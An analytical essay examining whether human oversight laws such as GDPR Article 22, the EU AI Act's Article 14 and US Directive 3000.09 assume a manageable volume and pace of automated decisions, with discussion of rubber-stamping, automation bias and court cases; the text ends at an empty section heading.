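# What human oversight law assumes about the speed and volume of AI decisions

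## Human oversight rules and what they take for granted

Human oversight means arrangements for people to monitor, correct, override or stop an automated system. Many laws require it when AI is used in serious matters, so a bank, a ministry or an army may use a system only if a person reviews it, supervises it or can shut it off. Most of these rules leave out the practical facts that determine whether oversight protects anybody, chiefly how many decisions there are, how fast they come, and whether the person can tell a bad one from a good one.

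Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shows how human oversight can fail in practice. Software compared the income that welfare recipients had declared with the tax office's records, and a mismatch often led to a debt notice. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing and validating the notices. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the scheme in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It reports that performance targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy, and that many employees processed them without proper review, a practice known as rubber-stamping.

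In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The company also handed much of the checking to software, and the share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. An organisation legally required to have a person approve every output could not hand approval to software, so it would have to hire more reviewers, slow down or rubber-stamp. The researchers found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, so the thinner review caused no sudden drop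 in quality, though reversals miss many defects.

### Three rules and their key phrases

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts significant decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". Because of the word "solely", the restriction does not cover decisions in which a person takes a real part.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which are systems in categories such as hiring or credit that face the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. They must be designed so that they can be "effectively overseen" by people while in use. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the enforcement of oversight duties, reads the article as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. The rules for the Act's listed high-risk uses were postponed and apply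 from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to the amendments by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

US Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy on weapons that can select and engage targets with some or no human help. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon in a memorandum to review and update the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

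Other governments have adopted similar conditions. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents on the subject from around the world. Canada, for instance, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State allows its agencies certain uses of facial recognition only if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review".

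### Gates and switches

Lawyers and engineers usually describe the person's position as "in the loop" or "on the loop", and they use both phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can step in to prevent, change or override them.

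The two arrangements are adjacent levels on an influential scale of automation published in 2000. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts. On the scale this is one more step up in machine authority, but Baum and Laux see it as a change in the kind of role the person has. The difference matters most when the person is overloaded and does nothing. At level five cases then queue up and somebody comes under pressure to clear them by rubber-stamping, while at level six the machine's choice takes effect without anyone having looked at it.

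A gate can therefore offer very little protection, because someone who must click "approve" on every output is in the loop even if they barely think about it. Baum and Laux read the GDPR's "solely" as pointing naturally to a gate and the AI Act's "effectively overseen" as pointing to a switch. They argue that a well-prepared person at a switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gatekeeper. They reserve the term "human oversight" for people on the loop, but legal usage is broader, and Green's survey of oversight rules includes those that give a person the final decision.

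Baum and Laux distinguish three forms of on-the-loop oversight by when people act. In synchronous oversight, a person can correct a decision before it takes effect, typically by watching the system as it runs. A batch of decisions held overnight for review also qualifies, however long the review takes, because corrections can still be made before the decisions take effect. In asynchronous oversight, a person reviews the logs daily or weekly and adjusts how the system will behave in future. In anticipatory oversight, people set and revise limits on the system's actions before it acts.

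Their example is an autonomous car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car picks its own route around traffic unless the driver objects, so the driver is on the loop for routing. In an emergency, the car brakes by itself, and the braking is over before anyone could correct it. A person can still adjust the settings beforehand, such as how sensitive the brakes are or at what distance they trigger, perhaps within a range fixed by law. This is anticipatory oversight, the only one of the three kinds that affects the individual act of braking, though it does so indirectly.

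Of the three forms of oversight, only synchronous oversight can correct an individual decision as it is made. If a system wrongly rejects an applicant on Monday, a log review on Friday does not help them unless somebody reopens the file. Anticipatory oversight limits which decisions the system may make but leaves each individual decision to the system. On this account, a limit that nobody can revise once the system is running is ordinary design rather than oversight. AI agents take a series of actions towards a goal without approval of each one. Baum and Laux think anticipatory oversight may remain workable for these agents when speed and scale make the other two forms unworkable, but they do not test the idea.

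### What makes an assumption implicit

An implicit assumption of a rule is a condition that the rule does not state but that must hold for the rule to achieve its purpose. We can identify one by asking whether, if the condition were false, an organisation could follow the rule to the letter without achieving its purpose. For example, suppose a rule requires a person to approve every refusal of a benefit, and one clerk faces 10,000 refusals in an eight-hour day. The clerk has just under three seconds for each, so the office can comply with the rule without giving any applicant a useful review. The implicit assumption is that the number of cases is manageable.

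Unlike an assumption, a stated condition can be checked and enforced. The US directive contains one, requiring weapons to complete an engagement within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or obtain further input from the operator. Colorado's new rules on automated hiring decisions, which Staney (2026) describes for recruiters in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, are a partial example. From January 2027, if an employer's staff review a score or ranking of a candidate before or during the decision, the state will presume that it influenced the outcome. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence about the person who decided, including how much time that person had, although the rules set no minimum time, going by Staney's account.

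A rule can implicitly assume that reviewers will cope even if legislators doubted it or never thought about it, because the rule works only if reviewers do cope. Green provides evidence that such doubt is common. Policy documents rarely cite research on how people work with algorithms, and those that do usually express reservations, especially about people relying too much on the machine's advice. Under the AI Act, overseers are to remain alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, so the drafters plainly knew of the problem. The rule still works only if alertness is enough to overcome that bias.

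Whether three seconds per case is enough for human review depends on the purpose of the oversight rule, and people can reasonably disagree about that. It is too little time to catch errors, or to protect dignity by ensuring that nobody's fate is settled without another person considering it. But if the purpose is only to have a named person to hold responsible, approval without real review is enough. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in that position, who absorbs the blame without having had meaningful control. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on limiting the flow of AI output into review, takes up the term. Hardly any legislature would admit that its rule was only meant to give people someone to hold responsible, so it seems fair to hold oversight rules to one of the other two purposes.

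### Where to look for evidence

The rule does not state the condition, so the case for it has to rest on indirect evidence, starting with the wording. Article 14 refers to a person who can correctly interpret a system's output and disregard or override it, which presupposes that outputs arrive in a form and at a rate that allow interpretation. Such evidence is easy to find but not very strong, because statutes habitually refer to "the output" or "the decision" in the singular, and the drafters may have meant nothing by it.

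Exceptions are better evidence of what drafters assumed, because a drafter who exempts a situation has usually noticed that the ordinary rule fits it badly. The US directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It waives that review for certain weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles by intercepting "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. An operator must supervise these weapons, and they may target only materiel. The waiver's significance is limited because the general duty to allow appropriate human judgment still applies, but it does show that the drafters considered both speed and volume to be special circumstances.

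Official cost estimates can be the most concrete evidence of what a law assumes. Governments often publish a forecast of what a proposed law will cost the organisations that must follow it, and a forecast of staff time implies a workload. Suppose an estimate allows 200 hours of oversight a year for a system that produces 100,000 decisions. That leaves about seven seconds per decision, so the officials either expected far fewer decisions or did not expect anyone to look at each one.

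Earlier versions of a rule, amendments and official explanations help show whether an omission was deliberate. When the Pentagon reissued its directive in 2023, it kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" unchanged, as CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted. The phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was intentional, because the right level of judgment varies with the environment in which a weapon operates. The absence of any minimum time for a decision is therefore unlikely to be accidental.

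### An official list of mistaken assumptions

In a September 2025 paper, the EDPS lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed, sorted into three groups.

| What the assumption concerns | Assumptions the EDPS considers flawed |
|---|---|
| The technology | Systems will operate within predetermined conditions; they will hand control to a person in unusual cases |
| How people and machines interact | Automation does not influence human judgment; a supervised decision is not an automated one; operators have the authority to decide; combining human and machine works better; operators have adequate means to override; transparency and explanations improve oversight; oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings |
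| How people behave | Operators know what to do; they are able to do it; their intentions fit the role |

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS classifies this as a case of inadequate means to override, though workload alone might have produced the same result.

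The list is useful, but it concerns practice, not statutes. The EDPS expressly declines to interpret any law and concentrates on oversight in real time. None of the twelve entries is specifically about volume or time. The EDPS later says that organisations should give their reviewers time, and it addresses volume in a passage on checking samples. Although it is a data protection authority, it accepts there that in fields such as welfare and policing it is often impractical for a person to oversee every decision as it happens.

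### Four assumptions to test

The 41 policies Green examined share what he calls "an uninterrogated assumption" that people are able to oversee algorithms effectively. This assumption is hard to test in such a broad form because it depends on several conditions. Four of them matter most for the rules described here, and any one can fail while the other three hold.

Human oversight rules first assume that the volume of decisions is manageable. Every organisation has a review capacity, the number of decisions its available staff can properly examine in a given period. *Flow-by-Flow* describes how this capacity is limited and grows slowly while outsiders can easily produce more material, and how review becomes nominal once the volume stays above capacity. A short peak does less harm, since staff can work off the backlog.

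Having enough time to intervene is a separate matter from volume. In the braking example, the car may brake only once a year, but no driver could correct it. The time available is the intervention window, which runs from the first sign of a problem to the moment its effect can no longer be prevented or undone. Adding reviewers does not lengthen this window.

The rules also assume that a reviewer can pick out a single decision and judge it on its own. The car's driver was in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing, so which description fits depends on what counts as "the decision". This is fairly clear for a single loan application, but much less so for an AI agent that takes hundreds of small steps, which together amount to a decision even though none of them looks like one.

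Finally, the rules work only if the reviewer can recognise errors. In a 1983 passage that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that organisations install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal accountability for AI agents, cites research finding that human oversight is hardest to scale up when tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify. On such tasks, a reviewer may approve a wrong answer even with few cases to review and plenty of time.

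## Article 22 of the GDPR and decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 generally bans software from making significant decisions about people without human involvement. Where it allows such decisions, it usually gives the person a right to human review. It contains no provision on caseloads or the time a reviewer needs.

### The four paragraphs

Article 22(1) gives everyone the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Data protection authorities treat the rule as a ban that binds organisations whether or not anyone objects, though a few scholars read the phrase "right not to be subject" to mean that people have to object before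 the rule protects them. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) reports that district courts in The Hague and Amsterdam followed the authorities' reading. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2023.

Article 22(2) lifts the ban if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must contain "suitable" safeguards, which the GDPR does not specify. Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because it had automated decisions about its riders on the contract ground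 without the required safeguards. Under Article 22(4), fully automated decisions may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Article 22's ban requires a person to take part in a decision before it affects anyone. Under the exceptions, the machine decides, and a person usually looks at the case only if the individual asks. In the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, for example, only a person may reject an application for social security benefits, but software may reject a credit card application if a person can review the rejection afterwards. Reviewers who act before a decision takes effect need time to think about each case, and later review works only if few people ask for it.

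### From a French law of 1978

The word "solely" is older than the GDPR. France's data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on automated processing that profiled their personality, even if a human also took part in the assessment. For administrative and private decisions, the law barred such processing only as the sole basis. The French drafters therefore had a stricter rule available but applied it only to courts.

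The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive used the lenient formula. Its Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things like their work performance, creditworthiness or conduct. Lazcoz and de Hert examined what the Commission wrote while the Directive was being prepared. In 1990 the Commission explained that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose their influence if an institution decides on the basis of their "data shadow" alone. In 1992 it added that the output of sophisticated programs appears objective and incontrovertible, and that a human decision-maker may attach too much weight to it, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities".

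The 1992 passage describes automation bias, in which a person is present but defers to the machine. Article 15, read literally, applied only when no person was involved. The drafters saw the problem but wrote a rule that misses it, unless courts read "solely" broadly enough to cover a reviewer who merely defers. For two decades, hardly any court had occasion to do so. Lazcoz and de Hert cite scholars who found that authorities rarely enforced Article 15 and that organisations easily got around it.

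The GDPR, which replaced the Directive in 2018, kept the word "solely". It added explicit consent as an exception and an express right to human intervention, where the Directive had only mentioned arrangements for people to put their point of view. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, the GDPR's preparatory documents do little to explain the purpose of Article 22, so the Commission's statements from 1990 and 1992 remain the best evidence of it.

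### The token reviewer

A bank's software might turn down 500 loan applications a day. If those refusals are final, the bank must fit within one of the three exceptions, tell applicants about the automated decision and the logic behind it, and in most cases offer them human review. The bank avoids all of these duties if a clerk confirms every refusal and the confirmation counts as human involvement. The rule therefore encourages the bank to add a reviewer without giving it much reason to pay for a good one.

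For years it was unclear how little human involvement would take a decision outside Article 22. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice interpreted Article 15 of the Directive in a case about credit reports from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. Some scholars concluded from the judgment that a nominal reviewer could also take a decision outside the GDPR's rule. Lazcoz and de Hert disagree, because that reading would defeat the whole protection.

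Adding a reviewer also makes the arrangement harder to uncover. The GDPR's special duties to explain automated decisions no longer apply once a person is involved, and Lazcoz and de Hert point out that no provision entitles the applicant to know that the reviewer exists. Applicants whose refusals a clerk approved without scrutiny therefore receive less information than applicants refused by a machine alone.

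The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the data protection authorities, published guidelines (WP251) in 2017 and revised them in 2018. The guidelines say that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it does not count as human involvement. Organisations should also record, according to the guidelines, how far humans are involved and at what stage, as part of a formal assessment of the risks to people's data.

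WP251 sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload, but its standard implies that a review takes a good deal of time, because the reviewer should consider all the relevant data. The legal scholar Maja Brkan, whom Lazcoz and de Hert quote, doubts that such a review is feasible when a system draws on many complex datasets, because a reviewer with limited capacity for data analysis could hardly justify a result different from the system's.

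The guidelines discuss volume under the contract exception, where they say that routine human involvement can be impractical because of the quantity of data. In their example, a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may need fully automated sifting to produce a shortlist. Extreme volume can therefore justify leaving people out of the process entirely. The guidelines do not address an employer with somewhat fewer applications who keeps a hurried manager in the process and therefore regards Article 22 as irrelevant.

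### Uber, Ola and SCHUFA

The best-known court cases about token review come from Amsterdam, where drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In 2021 the district court followed the guidelines' approach and held, as Lazcoz and de Hert report, that a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human intervention in making it. Ola's automated deductions from drivers' earnings met this test. The court rejected a claim by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud, because it accepted that Uber's staff had investigated the drivers. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about the account closures, finding that the staff's involvement had been little more than symbolic.

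The two Uber rulings applied much the same legal standard but differed over what the staff had actually done. Uber had employees in the process and could describe their role, which satisfied the first court but not the second. A driver outside the company could not have settled what the staff did without going to court.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice decided a new case about SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman credit, and she asked the bureau to explain her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued, among other things, that it supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the lender would have to explain the score without the information to do so, and the bureau, which has that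 information, would have no duty to share it.

The judgment makes a token reviewer at the lender much less useful for avoiding Article 22. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse consumer loan applications in almost all instances. A court can assess that pattern of outcomes without knowing how long any clerk looked at a file. The Court of Justice did not define how heavily a lender must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply. The gap in protection that concerned it also arose because two separate companies were involved, so it is less certain how far its reasoning extends to an employer that scores applicants and rejects them itself.

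### Recruiters with too many applications

*Meaningful human involvement*, a 2026 report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers how prior review works at such employers when there are many cases. Recruitment tools typically score candidates on their written answers and skills tests, and hiring managers then choose who goes through to the next stage. Most employers told the ICO that the tools only supported decisions, but the evidence it saw indicated that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions.

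Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on candidates' scores when there were many applications. In one case study, the tool labels candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can read everybody's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

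This way of working is rational for the employer, who wants to fill a post and learns little from reading the answers of people the tool has ranked last. But it means that review goes mainly to those who least need protection. It also means that decisions made by the same manager, using the same tool on the same afternoon, can have different legal status. The rules on automated decisions apply to a rejected candidate's file but not to a successful candidate's, which gets proper human consideration.

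The regulator says it frequently saw signs of this pattern, but gives no rate. It also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals by Zinc, a background-check company, in which 37% said they fully automated rejections. A supplier's survey is weak evidence of how common the practice is, but it does suggest that many recruiters admit to rejecting candidates without human review.

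The ICO does not accept that designing an employer's scoring system and choosing its weights counts as meaningful human involvement, because that work comes long before any decision about an actual candidate. Oversight at the design stage, however careful, therefore cannot take a decision outside these rules. It counts for more under the AI Act, whose test concerns design.

### Whether anyone can detect it

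Supporters of Article 22 have a good reply to the charge that it invites rubber-stamping. The guidelines, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and the ICO all treat a decision as solely automated if the human reviewer's role is purely symbolic. On this view, the law has already closed the loophole, and an organisation that relies on such a reviewer to avoid Article 22 is breaking the law.

The reply is right about the law, but it depends on somebody noticing. After the ICO's findings, the question has to be answered separately for each rejected candidate, and a large employer may reject thousands. The most useful evidence is a record of how long each file was open, since a manager cannot read a candidate's answers in two seconds. How often reviewers disagree with the machine is harder to interpret, because a manager who always agrees with the score may be careless or may be working with a very good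 tool. Comparing scores with outcomes, as in the SCHUFA case, has the same weakness.

The organisation holds whatever evidence there is, and the rejected candidate usually does not know it exists. The GDPR's accountability principle partly makes up for this by requiring organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. Lazcoz and de Hert base their case for human intervention on this principle. They argue that we can learn little from an individual right about whether the intervention is meaningful, and that organisations should have to gather evidence on it in their impact assessments, both before they introduce a system and throughout its use. This would help a great deal if regulators read the assessments. But an employer that believes its managers are reviewing candidates, as most of those in the ICO's study apparently did, will say so in its assessment.

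Investigators can detect the rubber-stamping of large numbers of decisions if they obtain records that include timings. The ICO did this by examining how employers worked in practice. The Uber drivers needed two rounds of litigation to establish the facts about a few account closures. Neither method comes close to checking high-volume decisions routinely, so the case law probably does more to deter blatant rubber-stamping than to prevent ordinary hasty review.

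### When everyone asks for a review

Review on request avoids much of this difficulty because the reviewer sees only the contested cases. A lender that makes a million automated decisions a year and receives objections to one in a thousand has 1,000 files to reopen, which a small team can handle with care. If one person in ten objects, the lender has 100,000 files to reopen, and review on request runs into the same problem as prior review.

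The GDPR makes a small allowance for the volume of requests. An organisation normally has a month to respond to a request, and may take two more months if the complexity and number of requests require it. This helps with a temporary surge, but a permanent increase would use up the extra time and leave a growing backlog. Under WP251, a review requested after a decision should meet the same standard as a review before it. The reviewer must also consider anything new that the person submits, so each case should take longer than a prior review.

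Receiving few requests is convenient for the organisation, but it doesn't show that its decisions are sound. Lazcoz and de Hert summarise the computer scientist Reuben Binns's argument that a successful challenge takes resources that some people have more of than others, so the remedy tends to favour those who are already better off. The remedy can also catch only wrongful refusals, because people who are wrongly granted something have no reason to complain.

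The effort of writing an objection has so far helped to keep the number of requests for review low. Software that drafts objections would remove much of that effort, and requests could then exceed review capacity in the way *Flow-by-Flow* describes. Wider access to review would benefit the people concerned, and it would also show whether organisations had enough staff to review more than a few cases.

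### The British replacement

The UK kept the GDPR in national law after leaving the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Lazcoz and de Hert had recommended much the same wording for the EU text. Organisations must also consider how far they reached the decision by profiling, which should make it harder to claim meaningful involvement when a clerk simply follows a score. Under Article 22D, ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. They could set a minimum review time or a maximum caseload, but the Act itself contains neither.

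The larger change is the removal of the general ban. Organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C, which require them to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data. The ICO therefore says employers can either ensure meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate or automate openly and apply the safeguards.

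Organizations can now justify openly automated decisions so easily that they have much less reason to add a token human reviewer. This makes them more honest about automation, but it also means that many more people get human review only if they ask for it. A popular employer may reject tens of thousands of applicants a year, all of whom could ask for a person to review the decision, and the rule works only as long as most of them do not.

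### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may move part of the way in the same direction. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, including the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal turns Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also describes a move away from the general ban. The three grounds for automation would stay the same, however, so this shift is partly presentational.

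The new test for contracts would probably matter more in practice. An organisation that relies on a contract currently has to show that full automation is necessary. According to WP251, it is not necessary if effective and less intrusive means exist, and having a person decide can be one of them. Under the Commission's proposal, automation could count as necessary even where a person could take the same decision.

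Member states resisted the first of these changes and accepted the second. In March 2026 EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed an early compromise in the Council, where national governments negotiate, because it had dropped the weakening of Article 22. By April the presidency had presented another version. The accompanying note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), explains that this version keeps Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exemptions but clarifies the contract test in the preamble. The June draft mandate, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), includes the same clarification, under which an organisation would not be barred from automating a decision just because a person could also take it.

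| Version | Fully automated decisions with significant effects | Contract ground when a person could decide instead |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 today | Ban with three exceptions | Doubtful under WP251 |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | General permission with safeguards; stricter rules for sensitive data | No longer needed for most decisions |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Permission on the same three grounds | Available |
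| Council draft mandate, June 2026 | Ban with three exceptions | Available, according to the preamble |

Volume would matter less under either EU text. The employer in the guidelines could justify automated sifting because it had tens of thousands of applications. Under the new contract test, an employer with 200 applications could make a similar argument, even though a manager could read them all in a few days. More decisions would then move from prior review to review on request, as in the UK.

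The Omnibus could also make it harder for people to find out about token human review. The GDPR lets them ask for the data that an organisation holds about them, and the proposal would make it easier for organisations to refuse or charge for requests they consider abusive. Uber drivers used data requests to defend their rights as workers, according to the netzpolitik.org page *Digitaler Omnibus*. The page also reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes that the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data protection rights.

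The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The Council can start negotiations with the European Parliament only when Parliament has its own position, which Rudl reported was due in February. That timetable now looks doubtful. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its talks because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. National leaders had called for agreement on all pending omnibus packages by the end of 2026. This package will miss that deadline, and Article 22 continues to apply in its original form.

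## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and effective oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee an AI system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a person took part in a decision. Whether people can oversee a system depends mainly on its design, so the Article 14 duty falls on the provider, which develops or markets the system. The deployer, which uses the system, has its own duties under Article 26. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies how many decisions one person can oversee or how much time that person needs.

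The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online guide to the Act, gives the current wording of the article. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems, including their interfaces, to be designed for effective oversight. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

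Article 14 does not explain how to tell whether oversight is effective. Paragraph 4 comes closest, with a list of what overseers must be able to do.

### Five abilities and the time they take

Providers must supply the system in a way that gives overseers the five abilities below, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each makes a different demand on their time.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | Time and attention it takes | What changes with more or faster decisions |
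|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Training beforehand, then steady attention while the system runs | Overall trends remain visible, but errors that affect few people become harder to spot |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Hardly any extra time, but constant alertness | A heavy workload makes alertness harder to sustain |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Seconds for a simple alert, many minutes for a complex file | Total time grows with each output examined |
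| (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Enough time to form an independent view of the case | Total time grows with volume, and the overseer must finish before the effect becomes irreversible |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Seconds to act, once the overseer has noticed a problem | Volume matters little, but the intervention window may be too short |

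The Act does not state how much time or attention any of the five abilities requires. Overseers should be able to "properly" understand the system, "duly" monitor it and "correctly" interpret its output. These adverbs set a standard of quality without specifying the time or number of staff needed to meet it. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) also find, in *Better together?*, a study of oversight and fairness, that the Act has no provisions on how long oversight should last or how organisations should arrange it.

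The abilities also compete for the same person's attention. An overseer who spends all day interpreting single outputs is not watching for trends on a dashboard, which in turn cannot show whether the system was right to refuse a particular applicant. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a recruitment tool whose provider has set a fairness threshold under which any group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. The tool invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which nobody could discover from one candidate's file. The figure alone doesn't show that the selection was unfair, since inviting one more woman would have closed the gap, and EU discrimination law does not simply follow the provider's threshold. The overseer would have to go back to the files to judge whether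 the selection was fair.

### Who controls the workload

Under Article 26(2), deployers must choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority, and must give them "the necessary support". The first three requirements describe the person, so a well-trained recruiter with full authority to overrule the software meets them even with 10,000 applications to review by Friday. "Support" might include enough colleagues, but the provision doesn't specify this, and Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources.

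Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, argues in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* that deployers must carry out oversight, even though no provision states this duty outright. His reason is that deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, and those instructions must describe the oversight measures. He therefore rejects a literal reading of Article 26(2), under which it only determines who should carry out oversight if there is any.

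A provider's instructions could in principle limit each person to 50 cases a day, and on Wojdyło's reading the deployer would have to comply. But Article 14 does not oblige providers to set a limit, and doing so would make a provider's product more expensive to run than a competitor's.

The Act's treatment of automation bias has a similar weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14(4)(b) is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias. Automation bias depends partly on the interface and instructions, which the provider controls, but also on workload, task complexity and the working environment, which the deployer largely controls. The explicit duty therefore falls on the provider, which cannot reduce overseers' caseloads. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty to the extent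 that they control the causes, and call this a plausible reading of the two articles together.

They also see a considerable risk that providers will assume they can meet the duty just by warning overseers about the bias. They think a warning would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so somebody has to assess whether the measures work. That seems right, since a warning in a manual doesn't give overseers more time to read a file. Stronger measures can also cause harm. A provider worried about liability might design the system to express so much doubt about its outputs that overseers reject good ones, which would harm the deployer and the people affected.

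Enforcement would be difficult even if courts accepted the demanding reading. A single wrong approval seldom proves automation bias, because the reviewer may simply have made a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists as expert witnesses, who could check decision time stamps for signs of inattention. The organisation under suspicion holds those records, as with token review under the GDPR.

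### Two people for every match

Article 14(5) is the only part of Article 14 that requires people to confirm a system's output before the deployer acts on it. It covers remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

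If a system produces 200 matches a day that somebody wants to act on, and each check takes three minutes, checking every match twice takes 20 hours of staff time a day. The number of faces scanned doesn't directly affect this total, because only those matches need checking. A system with many false matches would therefore be costly to run, which gives the deployer a reason to want a more accurate one.

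Recital 73 is part of the Act's preamble, which explains the provisions but does not itself impose duties. It says that the double check "should not pose unnecessary burden or delays", in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. It also says that the two people may come from the same organisation, that one of them may be the system's operator, and that it could be enough for the system to record their separate verifications automatically in its logs. Such a log would prove that two people confirmed a match, and with time stamps it could show how quickly, but not whether either of them looked carefully.

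The double check also has an exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies if EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exemption removes the check where people may need it most. The stated ground is proportionality, and lawmakers may have had urgent police operations in mind as much as busy border crossings. Even so, the only passage in Article 14 that requires people to check each result before anyone acts on it is also the one with an exemption and an official warning about delay, so the drafters evidently understood that checking individual outputs takes time.

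### An estimate of 200 hours a year

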